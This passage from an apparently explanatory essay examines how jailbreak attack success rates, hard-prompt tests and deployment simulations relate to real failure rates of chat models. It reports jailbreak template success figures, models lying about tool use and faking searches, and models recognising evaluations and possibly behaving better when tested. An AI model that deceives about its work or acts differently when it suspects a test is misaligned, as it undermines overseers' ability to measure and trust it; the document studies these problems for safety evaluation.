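If each conversation fails with probability pfd, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − pfd)^n. For a 95% bound, set this equal to 5% and solve:

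(1 − pfd)^n = 0.05

pfd = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true pfd were higher than 3/n, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A run of 300 conversations with no failures therefore supports a bound of about 1%, and a run of 3 million supports a bound of one in a million. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which explains Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million tests.

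No attack succeeded in the browser agent's 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of the attacks the agent faces in use, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. Since somebody chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, the bound doesn't strictly apply to real attacks.

Clustering weakens the bound further. If none of the invented suite's 1,000 prompts had succeeded, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but counting the ten templates as ten tests raises that bound to 26%.

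A judge that misses failures has a similar effect. If the judge catches a fraction TPR of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × TPR), so missing half of them doubles the bound.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian version, which gives the probability of future success directly. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has the following chance of running for a further time t:

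t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 50% confident that it will run for a billion hours without a failure, an observer must first see it run that long without one, unless there is other strong evidence that the software is good.

### The limits on proving very low rates

The billion-hour figure matches airliner regulations, which commonly call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is less strict than it sounds, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

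Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability required of life-critical software by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

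Fixing the software as failures appear doesn't solve the problem, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it was 1,054 units. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but reliability had improved less than fourfold.

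Industry has kept setting such targets anyway. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical systems, although another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor.

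They also correct readers who think they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the failure rates that testing can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and cheap computing has changed it. When tests are cheap, doubts about the test equipment and the judge matter more than the number of tests.

Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations takes about 3 million conversations without a failure, which a service with 10 million conversations a day handles in about seven hours. Confirming that none of them failed is harder, because at the 0.1% false positive rate used earlier, people would have to read about 3,000 false alarms. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 300 days of traffic, so the model would be tested while people were already using it.

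### Converting the invented suite

The suite of ten templates and 100 goals had an ASR of 12%. The following example uses invented traffic figures to show what this might mean for a deployed system. Suppose the same model runs a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 contain a harmful request. Most people who make harmful requests just ask, so 900 of the requests are plain, and we assume that 0.5% of these succeed. Another 90 use one of the nine weaker templates, which succeeded on 40 of 900 test prompts, or 4.4%. The last ten use template A, which succeeded on 80% of its test prompts.

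| Kind of harmful request | Conversations a day | Success rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| One of the nine weaker templates | 90 | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| Template A | 10 | 80% | 8.0 |
| All harmful requests | 1,000 | 1.65% | 16.5 |

The model fails on 1.65% of harmful requests. Its 16.5 failures a day, spread over all 10 million conversations, come to 1.65 per million, or about one in 600,000. The ASR of 12% is about seven times the first rate and 73,000 times the second. All three rates are correct, but they have different denominators: the prompts in the suite, the harmful requests people make, and all conversations.

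Template A accounts for 1% of the harmful requests but almost half of the failures, so patching it would be a good use of the developer's time. If the patch worked perfectly, the ASR would fall by two thirds, from 12% to 4%, but failures would fall by only about half, from 16.5 a day to 8.5. The ASR exaggerates the improvement because the suite has no plain requests, which the patch doesn't affect.

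The suite never measured plain requests, so the 0.5% is an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. If plain requests succeeded 5% of the time, they would cause 45 failures a day instead of 4.5, and the total would be 57. That rate is plausible for a weakly defended model, since the eight open-weight models in the MLCommons benchmark averaged 11% on plain goals, although the team had chosen those goals because some models failed on them. A developer could measure the rate in an afternoon by sending the 100 goals without templates.

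The table also assumes that the other 9,999,000 conversations never fail. If one in a million of them did, perhaps because the model answered an innocent question with dangerous information, that would add ten failures a day, more than template A causes.

The units also differ, because the test measured success per prompt while the service counts conversations. People who get a refusal often try again. If everyone with a plain request asked three times, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 1.5% of those conversations would end in a failure and the daily figure for plain requests would triple to about 13. Correcting for the judge's errors would lower the estimate. With the error rates assumed earlier, template A's true success rate was about 88% and the other nine templates may have had no real successes, which would cut the total from 16.5 to about 13.

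So 16.5 is a rough figure, but it is more useful than the 12% for deciding how many staff to assign to incidents, because each assumption behind it is explicit and the developer can check the most important ones.

### Reweighting and importance sampling

The conversion above is an example of reweighting: it takes results from a test with one mix of demands and recalculates them for another. The more general method is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately tests failure-prone demands more often than they occur in use and then corrects for having done so. If V(x) is the probability of choosing demand x for the test, each failure counts with a weight of Q(x)/V(x):

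estimated pfd = (1/n) Σ [Q(x) / V(x)] × F(x)

A demand that is a thousand times more common in the test than in use gets a weight of one thousandth. Whatever mix the tester chose, the estimate equals the true pfd on average, as long as every demand on which the system can fail had some chance of being in the test. Zhao notes that testers can therefore use a single campaign both to find failures and to estimate how often they happen.

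Sampling only harmful requests can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In the invented service, one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about ten of these, and would have an 85% chance of containing no failures. If the developer instead tested the model on a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests, it would expect 16 or 17 failures. Dividing the failure rate in this sample by 10,000 gives the rate per conversation, with one hundredth of the testing. However, the developer needs a way to identify harmful requests in the traffic, and the estimate will leave out any kind of request that its filter misses.

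The formula underestimates the failure rate when applied to the template suite. Template A made up 10% of the test prompts and makes up one in a million conversations, so each of its successes gets a weight of 1/100,000. The other nine templates made up 90% of the prompts and make up nine in a million conversations, so their successes get the same weight. The 120 successes in 1,000 prompts therefore become 1.2 failures per million conversations, or 12 a day, but the correct figure is 16.5 a day. Zhao writes, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions." Here, the missing 4.5 failures come from plain requests, which had no chance of being in the suite and so produced no successes to weight.

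Without an assumption about the plain requests, the developer can say only that they cause between zero and 900 failures a day, so harmful requests cause between 12 and 912 in total.

The two weights are equal only because the invented attackers use template A for a tenth of their wrapped requests, the same share as in the suite. If they used it for half, wrapped requests would cause about 42 failures a day instead of 12, but the ASR would still be 12%.

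Testing only a few requests of one kind is nearly as bad as testing none. Suppose the team had added ten plain requests to the suite. If none succeeded, the estimate for all 900 daily requests would be zero failures a day. If one succeeded, it would be 90, so a single response would decide most of the result. Zhao recommends checking for gaps in coverage and for extreme weights before trusting a reweighted figure.

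Requests grouped as the same kind can still have very different failure rates. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor therefore needs to know how people phrase a request as well as how often they make it. Template A's 80% was measured with one exact wording on the team's own 100 goals. Real users who half-remember the template, shorten it and ask for something else could succeed much less often, or more often.

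The profile itself is usually an estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to allow for this when the estimate comes from a small usage log. If m of M logged demands are of some kind, the method puts the expected share of that kind between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2, a log of 100 harmful requests that includes one use of template A gives a range of 1.0% to 2.9%. Template A would then cause between 8 and 24 failures among the service's 1,000 daily harmful requests, before allowing for sampling error. A log of 1,000 requests with ten uses narrows the range to 1.0% to 1.2%.

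Records of real conversations can replace many of these invented shares, but even the best logs contain little information about new uses or uses the provider can't see.

### Whose failure rate is it?

A profile describes one group of users, so the same model has a different failure rate for each group. The 1.65 failures per million conversations is an average over the whole service. The ten people with template A get harmful help 80% of the time, while a customer whose staff only ask about travel bookings may never see such a failure.

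In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. If the tasks are independent, a model with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure.

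The HIP-LLM method sorts tasks into domains such as coding and law, and divides each domain into narrower subdomains. Results for Python tasks also shift the estimate for C++ tasks, because both are coding, but they don't affect the estimate for law. The method then combines the estimates using the share of each kind of task in the user's work. Because experts seldom agree on a single prior belief about the model, the method starts from a range of prior beliefs and produces a range of answers.

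The profile can have a large effect even when nobody is attacking. Zhao, who also co-wrote HIP-LLM, reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A weighted average gives about 84% correct answers for a user whose work is 80% like the first set and 20% like the second, and about 62% for a user with the opposite mix. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the HIP-LLM experiments, because nobody had measured how real users divide their reading tasks.

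HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. A task can include several related prompts, so a conversation in which somebody tries five wordings of a request could count as one task. The method doesn't cover a chatbot that remembers a user across sessions, or an agent whose earlier actions change what it faces later.

Zhao illustrates a usable reliability claim with a hypothetical customer-support chatbot that answers billing questions. The company will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of billing conversations. The estimated rate from testing is 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept it. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish that. Zhao also recommends that the company record which version it tested, who the users were and how it judged failures,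 because a change in any of these can make the result out of date. Few published ASRs come with a comparable decision rule.

Applying this theory to jailbreaks stretches it past the limit that Zhao explicitly sets. The theory covers reliability, which is about how often a service fails under stated conditions of use, whereas security is about protecting the service from people who are trying to make it fail. Unlike the customers in the billing example, attackers search for questions that the chatbot gets wrong and choose their inputs in response to its defences, so a low average failure rate doesn't establish that a system is secure. Zhao recommends supporting a security claim with adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

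The daily count of 16.5 is still a fair estimate of how many harmful requests succeeded at the invented service yesterday, because those requests had definite frequencies. It is also a reasonable forecast for tomorrow if similar people send similar prompts. But if somebody posts template A on a popular forum tonight and 1,000 more people try it, the service will have about 800 more failures tomorrow, even though the model and its 12% ASR haven't changed.

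## How often failures occur in real conversations

In the invented service, one conversation in 10,000 contained a harmful request, and one harmful request in ten used a template. Public chat logs give some idea of the real shares, though most of these logs date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have much better data and publish little of it, but in 2026 OpenAI compared its test results with how its models behaved after release.

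### Harmful requests and templates in public logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by giving people free access to two ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to have their chats published. It has 1.04 million conversations, with 2.6 million user messages, from about 205,000 IP addresses.

At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of replies as toxic. The classifiers often disagreed, and only 3.73% of user messages were flagged by both. One classifier labeled 88.5% of the flagged user messages as sexual. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm, since a polite request for help with a pathogen contains no toxic language and an explicit story may hurt nobody.

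The share of user messages that get flagged depends heavily on who is using the service. The same classifier flagged 6.05% in WildChat, about 3% in another large public log, and 0.16% in a collection of chats that people chose to share. WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to type things they wouldn't type under their own names.

Zhao and colleagues also counted seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online and found 9,845 occurrences. They don't specify whether an occurrence is a message or a conversation, so the share is either 0.37% of messages or 0.95% of conversations. The prompts came from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total.

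The success rates of the seven prompts ranged from 16% to 71%, where success meant that a classifier flagged the reply. The prompt with the most users (531) worked least often, and the one with the fewest (45) worked most often. The average success rate is 55% if each prompt counts equally, which is the kind of average a test suite normally reports. It is 52% if each use counts equally and about 44% if each user does.

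If each occurrence was one message, the seven prompts account for less than 4% of the flagged user messages and about 3% of the flagged replies. The rest came from other jailbreaks or from people who asked directly, and the log doesn't separate the two. The log provides no evidence that famous templates cause most bad replies.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other collections. The user's text was toxic in 5.0% of them, and both the user's text and the reply were toxic in 1.6%. The 1.6% isn't the failure rate of any real service, because the collections include records of red-team events at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

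Creo and colleagues call the 1.6% successful jailbreaks, whatever the user intended, and report that jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations. Their definition makes this less surprising, because it counts a plain request for an explicit story as an attempt. Their results over time are more useful here, because they show the failure rate changing with little change in what users asked for. In WildChat, the toxicity of user messages stayed roughly constant, while the toxicity of replies dropped in June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a model update that month.

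*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks collected from forums and chat groups. The 129 prompts it sampled from less popular jailbreak communities had an average ASR of 64.4%, so obscure prompts can work well, but this result doesn't measure how many people use them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that real users' attacks contained a wider variety of tactics than three well-known sources of jailbreak templates, including some tactics that nobody had systematically documented. A test suite built from well-known templates therefore leaves out part of what users try.

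### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusual because it gives figures for real use alongside scores on deliberately hard tests. It covers conversations in which the user may be in distress and compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released that October. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores beside it.

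| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor replies in use | Acceptable replies on hard tests | Fall in poor replies on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

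The second and third columns measure how often these situations arise, not how often the model fails in them. In a typical week, about 1,500 of every million users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the model may respond well in most of those conversations. The number of people is useful for planning crisis support, while the share of messages is needed to estimate a failure rate per message.

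The August model gave poor replies in 73% of the hard mental-health tests. It would be wrong to apply that rate even to the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to go badly and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For real conversations, it published only the percentage by which poor replies fell, so readers can't calculate how often they still occur. But if the detection method finds all the messages that show these signs, poor replies to them can't exceed one per 10,000 messages overall.

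The hard tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas but did not predict its size well. On the tests, the update helped much more with psychosis and mania than with self-harm, but the estimated improvement in real conversations was the same for both. Both sets of figures depend on difficult judgements. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model produced disallowed content 7.4% of the time when OpenAI added known jailbreak templates to requests about non-violent crime. It did so 28% of the time on hard prompts about non-violent illicit behaviour that came from real use and had no template added. Jailbreaks presumably don't make the model safer, so the underlying requests probably differed, and the choice of requests probably mattered more than the template.

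### How Deployment Simulation works

A better way to find out whether a hard test tracks failures in use is to record its results for several models, release the models, and see what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI while testing a forecasting method called Deployment Simulation. The method has five steps:

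1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything that came before each message and deleting everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a judge label every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

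Suppose the judge flags 40 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment. The forecast is then 20 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often 20 categories of behaviour would occur. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

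The team made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones on April 20. The new forecasts came after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, and OpenAI already used them in its system cards and launch decisions.

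This is the most direct published test of whether failure rates on hard prompts track failure rates in real use. For each model and kind of harm, it compares a score on hard prompts with the rate measured after release.

### Hard prompts compared with real use

The table shows seven of the nine categories for GPT-5.4. Forecasts and real rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column is the failure rate on hard prompts divided by the real rate.

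| Harmful output | Failures on hard prompts | Simulation's forecast | Rate in use | Hard prompts ÷ use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 | 150 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 180 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0 |
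| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn failure rates on hard prompts into rates in real conversations. On hard prompts, failures involving graphic violence were much more common than those involving sexual content, but in real conversations sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence. The two zero rates on hard prompts are more worrying. GPT-5.4 had no recorded failures on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet in real conversations it helped with such crime in about 11 of every 100,000 replies. As Hamlet and Taylor would have expected, a collection of past failures becomes less informative once newer models handle those cases.

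A developer may care more about whether a problem is getting better or worse than about how often it occurs. Across three changes of model and nine categories, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), while the hard prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed in only five. The simulation was right in all five, but three of them were about extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts, so those prompts gave no prediction. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. A test that reads zero throughout while the real rate changes several times over still has a serious fault, but the evidence doesn't show that hard prompts are useless when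 they register some failures.

Some of the predictions were clearly wrong, though. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent crime more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both methods predicted less sexual content, but the real rate rose by two thirds.

Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 and the hard prompts for 16. The 92% figure therefore applies only to changes that turned out to be large, and nobody knows before release which changes those will be.

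### How accurate were the forecasts?

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That would be accurate enough for many decisions. For example, if a harm is expected 10 times a day, a true rate of 7 or 15 usually makes little practical difference.

Hard prompts can also be used to forecast real rates if the developer has data from earlier models to calibrate them. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the three earlier models' hard-prompt scores to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation came closer in six of the nine categories. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. The calibrated hard prompts did better on harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The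 overall difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the team doesn't treat it as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results.

The simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine, because last period's rate is difficult to improve on when the rate changes little.

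The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was close for one of the most common behaviours and far off for another. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. GPT-5.2 had made up facts 268 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better guess.

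To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again using its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from the simulated setting, where the software and tools did not behave exactly as in ChatGPT. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT's software and tools perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what future users will ask.

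Failure rates in real conversations also change while a model is deployed. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A deployment failure rate should therefore be reported with its dates as well as the model name.

OpenAI has since used the method for new releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The forecast for sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, although the hard-prompt score barely changed. For gore, failures on hard prompts rose from 20% to 29%, but the simulations showed no significant change. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the simulations or the hard-prompt tests were right. The card also reports that changes to the method prevented a fair check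 of the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

### Where the comparison falls short

The hard prompts in this study came from real conversations, not attack templates, so they should resemble real use more closely than a suite of ten wrappers and 100 goals does. If they were still an unreliable guide to changes in use, it is reasonable to doubt that template ASRs are a better one. This is an inference, because nobody has published the same comparison for a template suite.

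OpenAI also runs its hard prompts on the model alone, without the filters used in ChatGPT. Some of these prompts may not belong in the set. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced a low score on hate to requests for translations of offensive text, which its policies allow.

Williams and colleagues excluded users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. People with something to hide may well prefer some of these, and an attacker running thousands of automated attempts would probably use the API. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use better than deliberate attacks.

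The same judge, a GPT-5 model, labelled both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but errors common to both sets don't show up. If the judge missed half of all harassment, the forecast and the real rate would both be half the true figure, and the forecast would still look accurate. False flags are a particular concern at rates of a few per 100,000. A matching forecast shows that OpenAI can predict what its judge will flag, but people would need to check a sample to learn how much of it is harmful.

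The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. If the new model refuses a request and the user tries a different approach, the real conversation will run longer than the recorded one. The team tried simulating several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments. That result is plausible for ordinary users but may not hold for attackers, whose recorded messages were aimed at the old model's weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which excludes some of the most dangerous ones.

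### Models that recognise a test

Hard tests can also mislead if a model notices it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

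This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it was thinking about being tested at the time. To check, the team searched the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to tempt it into scheming, the model wrote 26.8% of the time that its alignment was being evaluated. It wrote this in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

None of the six groups was a jailbreak suite, and the problem may be smaller for those. A criminal who copies a red team's template sends the model the same text, so anything suspicious in the text will affect both replies. The problem is greater in tests of agents, where a model can detect that the company, files or customers are fake. If it then behaves better than it would in a real office, the test will understate the failure rate.

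Models can also show awareness of being evaluated in simulations based on real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Another model simulated the tools, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

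Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks), and its predecessor received 73 (0.135%). Part of this improvement would not be real if Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked by removing every task in which either model said it suspected one, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is useful evidence, but the check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

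### Simulation with public data

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, which is public. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

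That is a respectable result for conversations that were two to three years old. Estimates that are off by a factor of 2.44 can still distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but they can't detect the changes between one model and the next, many of which were smaller.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. WildChat contains little of either. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

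Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, on the 11 models that appear in both. They suggest that behaviour in everyday chats may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as poor judgement about when to refuse.

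The judge in this ranking was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. A different judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model. For the other three companies' models, nobody has compared the WildChat results with real failure rates, because only those companies have the conversations needed.

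## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, but much rarer failures can happen every day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million happens about 2,500 times a day. A team that tested 1,000 random messages would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

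### Why many failures can follow a clean test

A prompt that fails once may still have a nonzero chance of success on each attempt, called its elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. They took one reply to each request with randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 replies with it on. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful reply.

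| Model | Single reply | At least one of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors add up over repeated attempts and probably account for part of the last column. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its errors can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless they are far more frequent on that model.

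Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three ways to summarise the elicitation probabilities of a set of prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once.

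If the n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100,000 harmful requests in a month.

| Requests | Elicitation probability of each | Expected failures | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 91.4% |
| 9,990 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 36.8% |
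| 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.50 | 59.9% |
| All 100,000 | | 1.59 | 20.1% |

Multiplying the three chances of no failures gives 20.1%, so the aggregate risk is about 80%. The worst-query risk is 5%, and the behaviour frequency is 0.01% at a threshold of 1% and zero at a threshold of 50%. If the developer had tested 1,000 of these requests at random, with one reply each, they would have had a 98% chance of finding no failures.

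The aggregate risk approaches 100% as use grows, passing 99% after three months in this example. It is most useful for harms so serious that a single success matters. For more common harms, the expected number of failures is more informative. Dividing that number by the number of requests gives the failure rate, which is about 1.6 per 100,000 here.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

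A random test of 1,000 requests would probably include none of the ten worst ones in this example. The developer would have to estimate how bad the worst requests are from the milder ones in the test. Jones and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, these shares run from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.
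4. Fit a straight line and extend it. The score where the line reaches 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the highest score among 100,000 prompts.
5. Convert that score back to a probability.

A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast is based on it shrinking by another third with each further tenfold increase.

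| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

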